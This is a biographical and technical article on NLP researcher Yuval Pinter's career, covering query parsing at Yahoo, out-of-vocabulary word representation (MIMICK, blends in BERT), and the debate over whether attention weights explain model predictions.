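# Yuval Pinter's career and research, from Georgia Tech to Ben-Gurion University

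## Education, industry work and academic posts

Yuval Pinter is a computer scientist and linguist who works on natural language processing. He is a Senior Lecturer at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, where he heads the MeLeL lab. After earning degrees in computer science, mathematics and linguistics at Tel Aviv University, he worked for two software companies, then took a doctorate at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta. He was at Ben-Gurion by September 2021. He studies how a machine should represent a word, what counts as an explanation of a model's decision, and how to split text into the units that a model processes.

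### Embeddings, vocabularies and tokens

Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse and produce human language. Since the mid-2010s its main tool has been the neural network, a program that does arithmetic on lists of numbers and adjusts that arithmetic by training on examples. Images and sound convert easily into numbers, but text is harder. Pinter (2021), in *Integrating Approaches to Word Representation*, illustrates this difficulty with the sentence "The large white dog ate the hot dog left on the dining table." The word "dog" is spelled the same both times, but it first refers to an animal and then forms part of the name of a snack.

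The usual remedy is to give each word its own list of numbers, called a word embedding. Training sets the numbers so that words which turn up in similar contexts end up with similar lists. Here is a toy case with two numbers per word, where real systems use hundreds:

| Word | Embedding |
|---|---|
| dog | (0.9, 0.1) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.2) |
| table | (0.1, 0.9) |

Cosine similarity, a common measure of likeness, is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in two lists, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is about 0.99 for *dog* and *cat*, and about 0.22 for *dog* and *table*. Nobody chose a meaning for either column in advance. The psychologist Charles Osgood had tried choosing meanings in 1952, when he asked people to rate concepts on named scales such as cold to hot. Pinter considers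 dropping the labels the crucial step, because it let the number of columns depend on the available data and computing power instead of on a finished theory of meaning.

The vocabulary is the set of words that have a row in the table, three in the toy case. *Puppy* has no row, so it is an out-of-vocabulary (OOV) word, and the system has no information about it, even though any reader can see that it belongs near *dog*.

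A token is the unit of text that the system processes. Older systems mostly split text at spaces, so *an unbelievable dog* was three tokens. Current language models often split words into pieces, and one of them might divide the same phrase into five tokens: *an*, *un*, *believ*, *able*, *dog*. The vocabulary is then a list of pieces, each with an embedding.

### Tel Aviv, Ginger Software and Yahoo

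Pinter earned a BSc in computer science and mathematics and an MA in linguistics at Tel Aviv University, where he was a scholar of the Adi Lautman Interdisciplinary Program for Outstanding Students. His Ben-Gurion University staff profile, *Yuval Pinter*, gives this account but no years for either degree. The subject of his MA work is also unclear, since Tel Aviv University's *MA Theses*, which lists linguistics theses since 2001, has no entry under his name.

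He then worked as a computational linguist at Ginger Software, known for tools that correct English grammar and spelling, and as a research engineer at Yahoo Labs in Haifa. The Yahoo years are easier to date because he published there. His entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists five conference papers from 2014 to 2016. All five deal with the questions people put to search engines or to Yahoo Answers, a website where users answered each other's questions. In the earliest, Pinter and three Yahoo colleagues used grammatical analysis to decide which words of a question should count most in a search.

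His paper on the grammar of search queries shows his two trainings most clearly. A dependency parser is a program that works out a sentence's structure by linking every word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. In *make fake smoke*, the word *fake* depends on *smoke*, *smoke* depends on *make*, and *make* is the root. Parsers of the time learned from edited text such as news, where each sentence has one root. Given the search query *invent toy school project*, an ordinary parser read the last three words as one phrase, a "toy school project" for somebody to invent. The query is more likely two separate phrases, *invent toy* and *school project*, each with its own root.

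In *Syntactic Parsing of Web Queries with Question Intent*, Pinter, Reichart and Szpektor (2016) proposed that a query can contain several segments, each with its own root and no grammatical link to the others. They claimed that such queries follow their own grammar and are not just careless English. In queries that had led people to Yahoo Answers, they found that the root was a verb in 62.7% of cases, compared with 30.3% for web queries in general, most of which are bare noun phrases.

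To create a test set for parsers under the new grammar, the team marked the segments in 5,000 queries by hand and drew full trees for 4,000 of them. Pinter worked on both stages, according to the notes to the published data, *The Yahoo Query Treebank, V. 1.0* (Pinter, Reichart and Szpektor, 2016). The query *charter school graduate early*, for example, has two segments. The first is *charter school*, in which *school* is the root and *charter* modifies it. The second is *graduate early*, in which *graduate* is the root and *early* modifies it.

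Many cases required a linguist's judgement. The annotators split *big mac cost* in two because people are much more likely to write "cost of a big mac", so the three words don't make a natural phrase. They kept spelling mistakes and tried to work out what the writer had meant, but in *green chemistry.in day today life* they gave up on representing the word *in*.

The paper's technical contribution was a way to train without hand annotation, which is slow. When a person types a query and then clicks on a Yahoo Answers page, the page's title is usually a full question about the same thing. Someone who typed *beijing license plate restrictions* might click on "Does Beijing still have license plate restrictions?" The method treats the *have* between *Beijing* and *license* as a sign that the query breaks there. Pinter and colleagues used such cues to segment 7.5 million queries from click records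 automatically, then trained a program on them to find the breaks in new queries. The automatic labels were rough, scoring 64.5 on a sample of 100 queries, where perfect segmentation would score 100.

Their second method first turned the query into a question. It would expand *command prompt mac* into "what is a command prompt on a mac", parse that with an ordinary parser, and then delete the added words. The added *on* marked the boundary between two segments.

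The overall gain was small. The unaltered parser linked 75.4% of words correctly, the second method 77.1%, and a parser given the human segmentation 80.7%. About three-quarters of the test queries had only one segment, which left little to improve. The new grammar was meant for queries with several segments. On the 984 of these, the first method, which used a larger set of rougher labels, scored 67.5%, against 60.5% for the unaltered parser and 64.3% for a version trained on thousands of hand-segmented queries. Finding the breaks in those queries was still mostly unsolved, with a segmentation score of 42.2.

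Pinter's other main job at Yahoo was helping to run LiveQA, a public contest for question-answering systems. It was a track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which organises shared tests of search technology and is sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Overview* lists Pinter as one of the track's five coordinators. TREC's earlier question-answering tests had mostly used factual questions with answers in a collection of news articles, but LiveQA used newly posted, unanswered questions from Yahoo Answers. Each system had one minute to reply, in at most 1,000 characters. *Real users, real questions, real time* (Agichtein, Carmel and colleagues, 2015) describes the first run, on 31 August 2015, when 22 systems from 14 institutions received 1,340 questions, including "How does someone with one eye blink?", over 24 hours.

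For the second run, in May 2016, the organisers included answers written by Yahoo users, without telling the NIST judges which they were. *Overview of the TREC 2016 LiveQA Track* (Agichtein, Carmel and colleagues, 2016) reports that the answers users or the site had picked as best averaged 1.561 on a scale from 0 to 3. The top system, from Emory University, averaged 1.260 with help from live crowd workers within the one-minute limit. The next, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged 1.155. The comparison somewhat favours the Yahoo users, who had up to a week to reply. Even so, the judges found a good human answer for only about half of the questions, which suggests how hard the task was.

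### The doctorate at Georgia Tech

The 2016 LiveQA overview also helps to date Pinter's move to the United States. It lists him at both Yahoo Research and Georgia Tech, with a Georgia Tech e-mail address, while the parsing paper from June of that year lists only Yahoo. He most likely started the doctorate in 2016. He also co-wrote the 2017 overview of LiveQA's medical question-answering task.

Pinter's adviser in Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing was Jacob Eisenstein, a specialist in computational sociolinguistics, which uses computers to study how language varies with social setting. Eisenstein wrote a textbook on NLP, supervised six completed dissertations at Georgia Tech and is now a research scientist at Google. One of their early papers, written with Ian Stewart in 2018, was close to Eisenstein's specialty and dealt with Catalan independence and linguistic identity on social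 media. Most of their joint work was on word representation. Pinter also worked with other researchers during these years, including Sarah Wiegreffe, with whom he wrote a 2019 paper on explaining what neural networks do.

Pinter received a Bloomberg Data Science PhD Fellowship. According to Bloomberg's *Data Science academic engagement programs*, the fellowship is meant to help doctoral students produce research publications and open-source software. The company's grant programmes also let students collaborate with its data scientists.

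Georgia Tech evidently mislabelled Pinter's PhD proposal as a defence when it announced the event on 10 April 2020. A proposal is the stage at which a doctoral student presents the planned thesis to a committee for approval, and a defence that spring would have been a year too early. The first notice, *PhD Defense by Yuval Pinter* (2020), scheduled the event online for 23 April and has the title of the eventual dissertation, with an abstract that reads like a summary of finished work. A second notice, *PhD Proposal by Yuval Pinter* (2020), was posted on 22 April with the same date, hour, title and abstract, but calls the event a proposal.

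The defence came thirteen months later. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Yuval Pinter* (2021) announced it for 27 May 2021. The proposal committee had consisted of Eisenstein, Mark Riedl and Diyi Yang, all of Georgia Tech, and Dan Roth of the University of Pennsylvania. Wei Xu, also of Georgia Tech, joined them for the defence. The dissertation, *Integrating Distributional, Compositional, and Relational Approaches to Neural Word Representations* (Pinter, 2021), addresses the problem of words for which a system has no embedding. The university's repository dates it to 17 June 2021. dblp lists it under 2022, but the repository's date is the better evidence, and Pinter himself gives 2021.

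### Ben-Gurion University

Pinter was at Ben-Gurion University within months of the defence. His survey of word representation, dated September 2021, lists an e-mail address at the university's computer science department. According to his research profile at Ben-Gurion University, he became principal investigator in January 2022 on "Diacritization for the World's Scripts", a project funded by the United States-Israel Binational Science Foundation, with Michael Elhadad and Kyle Gorman as co-investigators. Diacritics are marks added to letters, such as the accents of French or the vowel points of Hebrew. Most modern Hebrew text omits the vowel points, so a program that restores them has to work out which word the writer meant.

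Pinter is a Senior Lecturer, the rank below associate professor in the Israeli system. In May 2024 his GitHub profile still listed him in the Department of Computer Science. He is now in the Institute for Applied AI Research, part of the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science, as a result of a university reorganisation rather than a new job. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science*, the university created the faculty in the summer of 2025 by merging the computer science department with the department of Software and Information Systems Engineering, and divided the faculty's research among five institutes. Pinter's institute has 20 scientists and aims to turn AI research into systems that people can use, in fields from healthcare to finance, according to Ben-Gurion University's *Institute for Applied AI Research*.

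He is also a founding member of the university's School of Brain Sciences and Cognition and has a research affiliation with its programme in statistics and data analysis. Ben-Gurion University lists two courses under his name, Natural Language Processing and Principles of Programming Languages. The MeLeL lab works on NLP, and much of its output concerns tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens before a model processes it. As of March 2026, dblp listed 35 of his conference papers, 20 of them from 2022 or later.

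## Representing words a model has never seen

Pinter's doctoral work dealt with out-of-vocabulary words, which people use but which have no embedding in a particular system, though they may have one in another. Enlarging a system's embedding table reduces the problem but cannot eliminate it. In his 2021 survey, Pinter cites András Kornai's statistical argument that languages have infinite vocabularies, and adds that memory limits would keep the tables incomplete even if vocabularies were finite.

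### One vector for every unknown word

The usual fallback was a single shared embedding for all unknown words. Developers replaced a small share of the words in the training text with a special marker and trained an embedding for that marker. The result was roughly an average over all the contexts in which a new word might appear. If this average were (0.5, 0.5) in the toy table, *puppy* and *Lyft* would both get that embedding, and their cosine similarity would be 1, the same as for a word compared with itself.

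Pinter calls this method "brutally simplistic", and the cases in his survey support that description. *Brunch* is a blend of *breakfast* and *lunch*, so the average of those two embeddings would put it near other meals and at about the right time of day. Averaging doesn't help with *Lyft*, an arbitrary company name that only outside knowledge can explain. A typing error often needs no new embedding, just a link to the word the writer meant. Deliberate misspellings are harder. *Looooong* usually means *long*, but a program that measures emotion would lose information by treating them alike. For a loanword such as *vespa*, a system could borrow the Italian embedding if it could translate between the Italian and English embeddings, but the result would be slightly wrong because *vespa* also means wasp in Italian.

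The dissertation combines three approaches to the problem:

- The distributional approach is the usual training from contexts, and it offers nothing for a word with no recorded contexts.
- The compositional approach builds the embedding from the word's parts, such as *un-*, *believe* and *-able*. Finding the parts automatically is difficult, because *reply* ends like *shortly* but contains no suffix.
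- The relational approach uses databases in which experts have recorded, for example, that an elm is a kind of tree. It can help with rare technical words, as far as the experts have covered them.

### MIMICK

Pinter's main compositional system was MIMICK, which Pinter, Guthrie and Eisenstein introduced in *Mimicking Word Embeddings using Subword RNNs* (2017). Several earlier methods learned from spelling while training the embeddings, so they needed the original text, which a user of somebody else's embeddings may not have. MIMICK needs only the finished table of embeddings. It trains on the words in that table, learning to predict each word's embedding from its spelling.

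Take the word *make*. Each letter has its own embedding of 20 numbers, random at first. One network goes through the letters from left to right and updates a running summary at each step, while a second does the same from right to left. A small further network turns the two final summaries into a list as long as a word embedding:

f(w) = O · tanh(T · [h₁; h₂] + b) + c

Here h₁ and h₂ are the two summaries, placed end to end, and training adjusts the numbers in O, T, b and c. The function tanh squeezes each value to between −1 and 1. Training minimises the squared distance between f(w) and the word's existing embedding, e_w, written ‖f(w) − e_w‖². In the toy table, *dog* is (0.9, 0.1). If the network produced (0.7, 0.2), the squared distance would be 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05, and training would adjust the letter embeddings and the networks slightly to reduce it.

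After 60 passes through the vocabulary, the program can produce an embedding for any string of letters, including *puppy*. But it is unlikely to put *puppy* near *dog*, because their spellings are unrelated.

Pinter and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 23 languages. They started with Polyglot, a collection of ready-made embeddings that represents each of a language's 100,000 most frequent words with 64 numbers. In the median language, 29.1% of the distinct words in a standard set of grammatically annotated texts still had no embedding.

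The words closest to a new word show what the network had learned. The misspelling *developiong* landed near *compromising* and *inflating*, and the surname *Vercellotti* near *Martinelli* and *Sabatini*. *Lawnmower* landed near *tradesman*, *bookmaker* and *hairdresser*, which have a similar form but unrelated meanings. In their conference slides, Pinter and colleagues gave the method ticks for surface form and syntax and a cross for meaning.

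RareWord, a set of 2,034 pairs of mostly uncommon English words, tests meaning more directly. A system's score is the rank correlation between its similarity estimates and people's ratings, multiplied by 100, so identical rankings would score 100 and unrelated ones about 0. Polyglot scored 8.7 when it used the same vector for every unknown word. Using MIMICK for the missing words raised that to 27.0. FastText, a set of embeddings with 300 numbers per word and a vocabulary 25 times larger than Polyglot's, scored 47.3.

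On the 862 pairs that Polyglot fully covered, Polyglot's real embeddings scored 40.8, while MIMICK's imitations of them scored only 17.9. An imitation is much better than a shared unknown vector, but it loses over half of the real embedding's information about similarity.

Grammar suited the method better. The second half of the paper tests part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The main rival was a character network that learned from the tagging examples themselves and tripled the training time. These are the percentages of correct labels for five of the languages, with only 5,000 tokens of training text:

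| Language | Unknown vector | MIMICK | Character network trained on tagging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 82.88 | 88.93 | 85.83 | 88.34 |
| Chinese | 80.84 | 85.69 | 81.84 | 85.53 |
| Russian | 87.40 | 89.72 | 88.65 | 90.91 |
| English | 87.48 | 88.45 | 88.89 | 88.89 |
| Vietnamese | 85.67 | 84.22 | 84.85 | 85.43 |

Chinese probably gained so much because it has thousands of characters. A small tagged text contains few of them, but Polyglot's 100,000 words cover almost all of them. With the full training texts, MIMICK beat the unknown vector in all 23 languages, but the rival network beat MIMICK in 22. The exception was Kazakh, which had fewer than 5,000 tokens to train on. MIMICK was therefore most useful where annotated text was scarce.

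The researchers also tested finer grammatical features such as gender, number and tense. With 5,000 tokens, MIMICK raised the Turkish score from 69.58 to 75.21 but lowered the Hebrew score from 75.35 to 68.57. The slides list Hebrew, Arabic and Vietnamese as "sore spots". Hebrew and Arabic often join several grammatical words into one written word, and Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so the units in the table often don't match single words.

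MIMICK's other limit was that it ignored the sentence around the new word. Pinter later worked on this problem with a group at Université Laval in Quebec. *Attending Form and Context to Generate Specialized Out-of-Vocabulary Words Representations* (Garneau, Leboeuf and colleagues, 2019) describes a network layer that uses both the word's spelling and the words around it.

### Predicting relations between concepts

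The relational part of the work used WordNet, a hand-built database of English that links concepts by relations such as "is a kind of" and "has part". WordNet is missing some entries, and someone adding one, such as *Indian lettuce*, must decide what it is a kind of. Programs for this task typically give each concept and each relation an embedding. One, TransE, adds the relation's embedding to that of the first concept and looks for concepts whose embeddings are close to the sum.

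Pinter and Eisenstein (2018), in *Predicting Semantic Relations using Global Graph Properties*, asked whether the structure of the whole network could improve such predictions. TransE scores each link separately, so it might predict that a cat is a kind of boat. In WordNet, a concept rarely has two parents in the "is a kind of" hierarchy and can never be its own ancestor. A program that already has a parent for *cat* should therefore treat *boat* as an unlikely second parent.

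Their system counts small patterns in the network, such as concepts with two parents or loops of three links. With 11 relations to combine, there were about 3,000 patterns. The score of a whole network is a weighted sum of these counts plus the TransE scores of its links. To set the weights, the researchers repeatedly replaced the target of a true link with a wrong one and trained the system to score the real network at least 1 point above each altered copy. The trained system then reordered TransE's 100 best guesses for each missing link.

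Mean reciprocal rank averages a score for each correct answer's position: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/10 for tenth. Multiplied by 100, it rose from 46.59 to 49.83 on the test set, and the share of correct answers in first place rose from 42.26% to 45.37%. When the query was for a part of Austria, TransE ranked Vienna tenth, below Germany, Hungary and France. Those countries were already recorded as parts of something else, mostly Europe, and the new system ranked Vienna first.

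The test hid single links between concepts already in WordNet, so it was easier than placing a new concept, which Pinter and Eisenstein left for later. They also tried using MIMICK to guess embeddings from spelling for the 32% of concepts that lacked one in an existing set. Again, a table with better coverage did better. Averaging FastText's embeddings for the words that name each concept scored one or two points higher.

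### New words in models built on word pieces

From about 2018, contextual language models, which compute a vector for each token from the sentence around it, replaced fixed word embeddings. Their tokens include pieces that can spell out any word, so nothing is strictly out of vocabulary, but a bad split can still mislead the model. If a model split *unbelievable* so that one piece was *eva*, that piece would carry whatever the model had learned from *Eva* and *evaluate*. According to Pinter, the common view was that the models' later layers compensate for such splits. He set out to test that view on truly new words.

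To collect new words, Pinter, Jacobs and Bittker (2020), in *NYTWIT*, used a Twitter bot that posted words appearing in the *New York Times* for the first time. It posted 2,587 words between November 2017 and March 2019. After the team removed typing errors, names, foreign words and repeats, 1,550 remained, which Pinter and Cassandra Jacobs sorted into 18 categories. The largest category, with 483 words, consisted of known words with a meaningful prefix or suffix, such as *pizzaless*. There were also 285 technical terms and 142 blends, including *chipster*, a Chicano hipster. The two annotators at first agreed on 65% of the words, which a reviewer thought low.

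The dataset's task is to predict a word's category. Always guessing the largest category is right 31.2% of the time. A simple classifier that used only sequences of one to three letters reached 48.4%. One that used vectors from BERT, Google's contextual model, reached 46.9% even with the whole sentence available. The team had not fine-tuned BERT for the task, so this was not its best possible score, but its vectors were evidently little help in identifying how a new word had originated.

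Blends are especially hard because they lose letters from their source words. In *Will it Unblend?*, Pinter, Jacobs and Eisenstein (2020) tested whether BERT could still recognize those words. They copied each sentence containing a blend, such as *shoptics*, and replaced the blend with its source words, *shop optics*. If BERT captured the blend's meaning, its vectors for the two versions should be similar. They did the same with 170 new compounds, such as *quizmaker*, which keep all their letters. The vectors for compounds were close to those for their source words in every layer, while the vectors for blends were much further away.

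BERT still did worse on blends than on compounds when the researchers compared those whose parts had the same relation in meaning, so stranger combinations of meaning don't seem to explain the gap. They then made artificial blends, which they called "smoothies", by removing letters from the compounds, turning *junk* and *time* into *junime*. BERT did about as badly on these as on real blends, which is good evidence that the missing letters were the cause. BERT's own splitter divided only 22% of the blends correctly, but giving BERT the correct divisions barely helped.

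In a final test, the researchers supplied the correct division of each blend and tested whether BERT could identify the two source words. They replaced the blend with two blanks and ranked the possible pairs by the probabilities BERT gave them. The top pair was right for 26.4% of blends, compared with 12.7% when BERT did not have the sentence. Some articles contained strong clues, such as the one with *eggcessories*, which mentioned eggs repeatedly.

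In his dissertation, Pinter uses work of this kind to argue that the OOV problem persists in models built on word pieces, and he applies a combined model to address it. This is most likely the system that Pinter, Dredze and colleagues (2021) describe in *Learning to Look Inside*. It adds a small character network to an existing language model and, much like MIMICK, trains it to approximate the model's own embeddings. One motivation was a tweet in which BERT's tokenizer split the hashtag *#4thofjuly* into fragments that hid the word *July*.

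Training with the character network raised BERT's score on the *New York Times* words from 45.2 to 53.6, even though the network was switched off during the task itself. Using it during the task for most of the words that BERT would have split lowered the score to 34.8. The character vectors helped GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, find names in tweets, raising its score from 26.7 to 32.5. On tasks that depended on a whole sentence or passage, extra training on tweets usually helped as much without any character network.

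Later work suggests that the common view was partly right. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the vector at the last piece of a split word in Meta's Llama 2 and fed it back to the model with a request to repeat the word. The model produced the full word from at least one layer's vector in 77.4% of cases. However, the words came from Wikipedia, so many of them had probably appeared in the model's training data.

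Models have more trouble with words coined after their training ended. Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) found in *KoAGE* that 13 commercial models could define an average of 34.7% of Korean words coined before their training ended, but only 11.1% of later ones. Giving the models one example sentence raised the second figure to 31.2%. Much of that gap reflects missing knowledge, since a reader might not guess a new word's meaning from its spelling either. *CNeo-Bench* (2026) comes closer to Pinter's claim with its finding that, for some types of new Chinese word, models described the meaning correctly but could not recover the original expression behind the word.

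## Attention weights, explanation and the work with Sarah Wiegreffe

Pinter's work on spelling led him to interpretability, research that aims to make the workings of trained models understandable. He had tuned MIMICK on a few languages and used the same settings for the rest. In *Character Eyes* (2019), Pinter, Marone and Eisenstein asked whether networks that read words letter by letter work the same way in every language.

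They trained part-of-speech taggers for 24 languages. Each tagger had 128 units, half reading the word forwards and half backwards. A unit is a single number in the network's running summary of the word, and it changes with each letter. They recorded how active each unit was, on average, over the letters of common words, then calculated the mutual information between that activity and the word's part of speech. Mutual information is 0 for a unit that responds the same way to every part of speech, and about 0.69 for one that perfectly separates two equally common parts of speech.

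The scores, summed over all units, ranged from 71.0 for Tamil to 8.4 for Hindi, with 16.0 for English and 11.4 for Hebrew. Tamil builds words by chaining distinct pieces, so the same letters regularly mark the same grammatical role. Hebrew often marks grammar by changing the pattern inside a word, which leaves fewer fixed strings for a unit to detect. Language type doesn't explain everything, since Basque also chains its pieces but scored only 20.6.

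English puts most of its grammatical markers at the ends of words, and 80% of the most informative English units read words backwards, so they processed the ending first. In Coptic, which favours prefixes, 71% read forwards. Pinter and colleagues suggested that a unit reacts to the marker early in its run and then stays active for the rest of the word. Coptic was the only prefixing language they had, so the evidence for prefixing languages is thin. In languages that build words by chaining distinct pieces, making all 128 units read forwards raised accuracy by an average of 0.59 percentage points, while making them all read backwards lowered it by 0.15.

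### From a Medium post to a joint paper

Pinter's next work on interpretability began as a reply to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which argued against a popular way of explaining what language-processing models do. Pinter answered in a blog post on Medium, and Jain and Wallace responded with a post and a revised paper. Pinter's argument grew into a paper with new experiments, *Attention is not not Explanation*, which he wrote with Sarah Wiegreffe, another Georgia Tech doctoral student, as equal co-author.

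Wiegreffe had used attention as an explanation herself. Her CV lists two papers on medical text with Eisenstein, Pinter's adviser. The first, from 2018, was about assigning diagnostic codes to hospital notes. A note about a patient who fell at home, for example, should get the code for home accidents, and attention weights can point to the passage that supports it. According to *Making AI More Understandable—and Controllable* (2026), a profile by UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, her first paper on health records made her realise how hard it was to guarantee that such explanations matched the model's reasoning. That made the explanations less useful to physicians.

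Wiegreffe finished her doctorate in 2022 and spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. She is now an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, according to the university's *Sarah Wiegreffe on Understanding AI Systems*.

### Attention weights and two kinds of explanation

Attention weights are numbers, one for each position in the input, that sum to one and set how much each position contributes to the model's next computation. In the models under dispute, a network first read the text in both directions and produced a list of numbers, or vector, for each word. The attention component then gave each vector a weight and added them up:

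h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ to hₙ are the vectors, α₁ to αₙ are their weights, and h is the total from which the model made its prediction. If a model rated the review *a wonderful film* as positive with weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, shading each word by its weight would suggest that *wonderful* was the reason.

However, each vector also contains information from neighbouring words. Suppose each vector is a single number for how positive the text seems, and the network has spread the effect of *wonderful* across the phrase, so the three vectors are 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6. The weighted total is 1.51, and swapping the first two weights gives 1.45. The prediction would hardly change, but the shading would now suggest that the model had relied on *a*.

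Whether that matters depends on what an explanation is for. A plausible explanation convinces people, while a faithful one reflects how the model actually reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference with a system that predicts rain in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*. The system's explanation might cite atmospheric pressure, which sounds sensible, or an angry god of thunder. If the system really did base its forecasts on the god of thunder, the second explanation would be faithful but implausible, and the designer would need to know about it. A plausible explanation can help build users' trust, but it could also hide such a fault.

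### The argument against attention

Jain and Wallace were concerned with faithful explanation. Their argument has three premises:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. If they faithfully explain it, very different weights should also lead to a different prediction.
3. In standard models, neither of these things happens consistently.

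They concluded that attention weights do not, in general, explain predictions.

They compared the weights with how sensitive the prediction was to small changes in each word's input, and with how much the prediction changed when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention and sensitivity had an average correlation of about 0.37. In a simpler model that did not mix neighbouring words, it was about 0.65, which suggests that the mixing caused much of the disagreement.

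They then kept each trained model's word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised *waste*. The researchers found other weights that emphasised *was* and left the model's score at 0.01, where 0 is fully negative. They could do this for many texts, but when hospital notes indicated diabetes, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

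In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently found similar evidence. When they removed the item with the highest attention weight, the model's decision usually stayed the same. They concluded that attention was a noisy guide to importance, even for the vectors that the attention component received directly.

### Two objections

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results as convincing but objected to the experiments with altered weights.

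One objection is that attention weights cannot be separated from the model that computes them, because the attention component and the rest of the network train together and adapt to each other. Jain and Wallace replaced the attention component's output with weights they had found separately for each text. They had not shown that any single trained model would produce those weights, so the alternatives did not necessarily explain anything a model would do.

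The other argument is that an explanation can be true without being the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to one number, so it isn't surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

Jain and Wallace replied to the Medium post and partly accepted both of its points, according to the summary in Jain and Wiegreffe's *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (2023). They agreed that several valid causes could exist, but asked whether attention shows which one the model used. They also asked why researchers keep publishing examples shaded to show attention weights if the weights mean little apart from the model. These are good questions for anyone who wants a faithful explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that demanding a unique explanation makes sense under a strict definition of faithful explanation. Their second objection is therefore strongest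 as a defence of plausible explanations, which they thought researchers should test on people.

### Four tests

The rest of the paper proposes tests that researchers can run on their own models. Most of the results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the model needs attention at all by retraining it with every word given the same weight. On AG News, where the task is to tell world news from business news, the score barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. On the hospital notes for diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped AG News and another news dataset from the later tests, reasoning that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Some of Jain and Wallace's evidence came from tasks like these, in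 which the attention weights made almost no difference to the score.

To measure how much attention varies by chance, they next trained eight models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, the models gave similar weights to the same words. On notes from patients without diabetes, the weights already differed widely from one model to another. Finding very different weights for those notes is therefore less impressive, but the variation also gives reason to doubt the weights as an explanation.

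For the third test they trained a complete model to act as an adversary, which met their own objection about separability. It had to copy the original model's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible, and it had to do so with one set of parameters for all texts. Training minimised this quantity:

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term is the difference between the adversary's predictions, ŷₐ, and the original's, ŷ_b. The second is the distance between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards it.

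The adversary often succeeded. The paper measures the distance between two sets of weights on a scale from 0 to about 0.69. With λ at 0.001, the IMDb adversary reached a distance of 0.615 and still scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. The diabetes adversary reached 0.646, but its score dropped from 0.775 to 0.690. A milder version kept the full score at a distance of 0.409. A trained adversary generally had to change its predictions more than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search did to move attention equally far. Wiegreffe and Pinter called the earlier result "a considerable exaggeration".

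The last test asks whether the weights are any use outside the model that learned them. Wiegreffe and Pinter built a simpler network that processed each word without seeing its neighbours, then combined the results using weights from elsewhere. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
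| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped the simpler network more than the weights it learned itself. On IMDb and SST, the adversary's weights were worse than weighting all words equally. The exception was Anemia, a task of distinguishing chronic from acute cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the large share of positive examples and the small number of indicative words in those notes, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the original's.

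This is good evidence that ordinary training puts attention on informative words, but weaker evidence that the weights are faithful. The IMDb adversary predicted as well as the original model while attending to words that were little help to the simpler network, so it must have obtained useful information in some other way. The original model could have done the same.

Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that adversaries of this kind can be found for some classification tasks, as Jain and Wallace had supposed. They wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. They recommended testing each model and dataset separately.

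### From rivals to co-authors

The two sides then worked together on *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), by Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace. They built faithfulness into the system instead of looking for it afterwards. The system uses attention weights from BERT to select part of a text, then classifies the text from that part alone. The other words cannot affect the final classification, so the selection is a faithful account of the classifier's input. It doesn't explain why those words were selected or how the classifier used them.

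Pinter also helped organise the 2021 edition of BlackboxNLP, an annual workshop on analysing and interpreting neural networks for language. Wiegreffe was an organiser the following year.

By the time they gave a joint talk on the dispute in December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed on most of it. Both teams had found adversarial weights, and both thought that attention's value as an explanation depended on the model and the data. Jain and Wiegreffe also interpreted the trained adversaries less favourably than in the 2019 paper. On this reading, the small changes in prediction and the high variation between random starts would count against attention as a faithful explanation. Explanations are also hard to check because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare them with.

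The original question is harder to answer for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models. The 2019 models had one attention component, while a transformer has many, called heads, arranged in layers, so the vectors mix again at every layer. Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a version of Meta's LLaMA with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a 100-token input. They judged that attention was no longer very useful for explaining single predictions, but still important for studying how transformers work in general. Some heads, for instance, specialise in particular grammatical relations.

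*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the question as contested and notes that most of the earlier evidence came from classifiers. Its experiments use text-generating models, including GPT-2 and two versions of LLaMA 3.2. They shift 16–24% of the attention and check whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction, which is a more direct test than measuring correlations.

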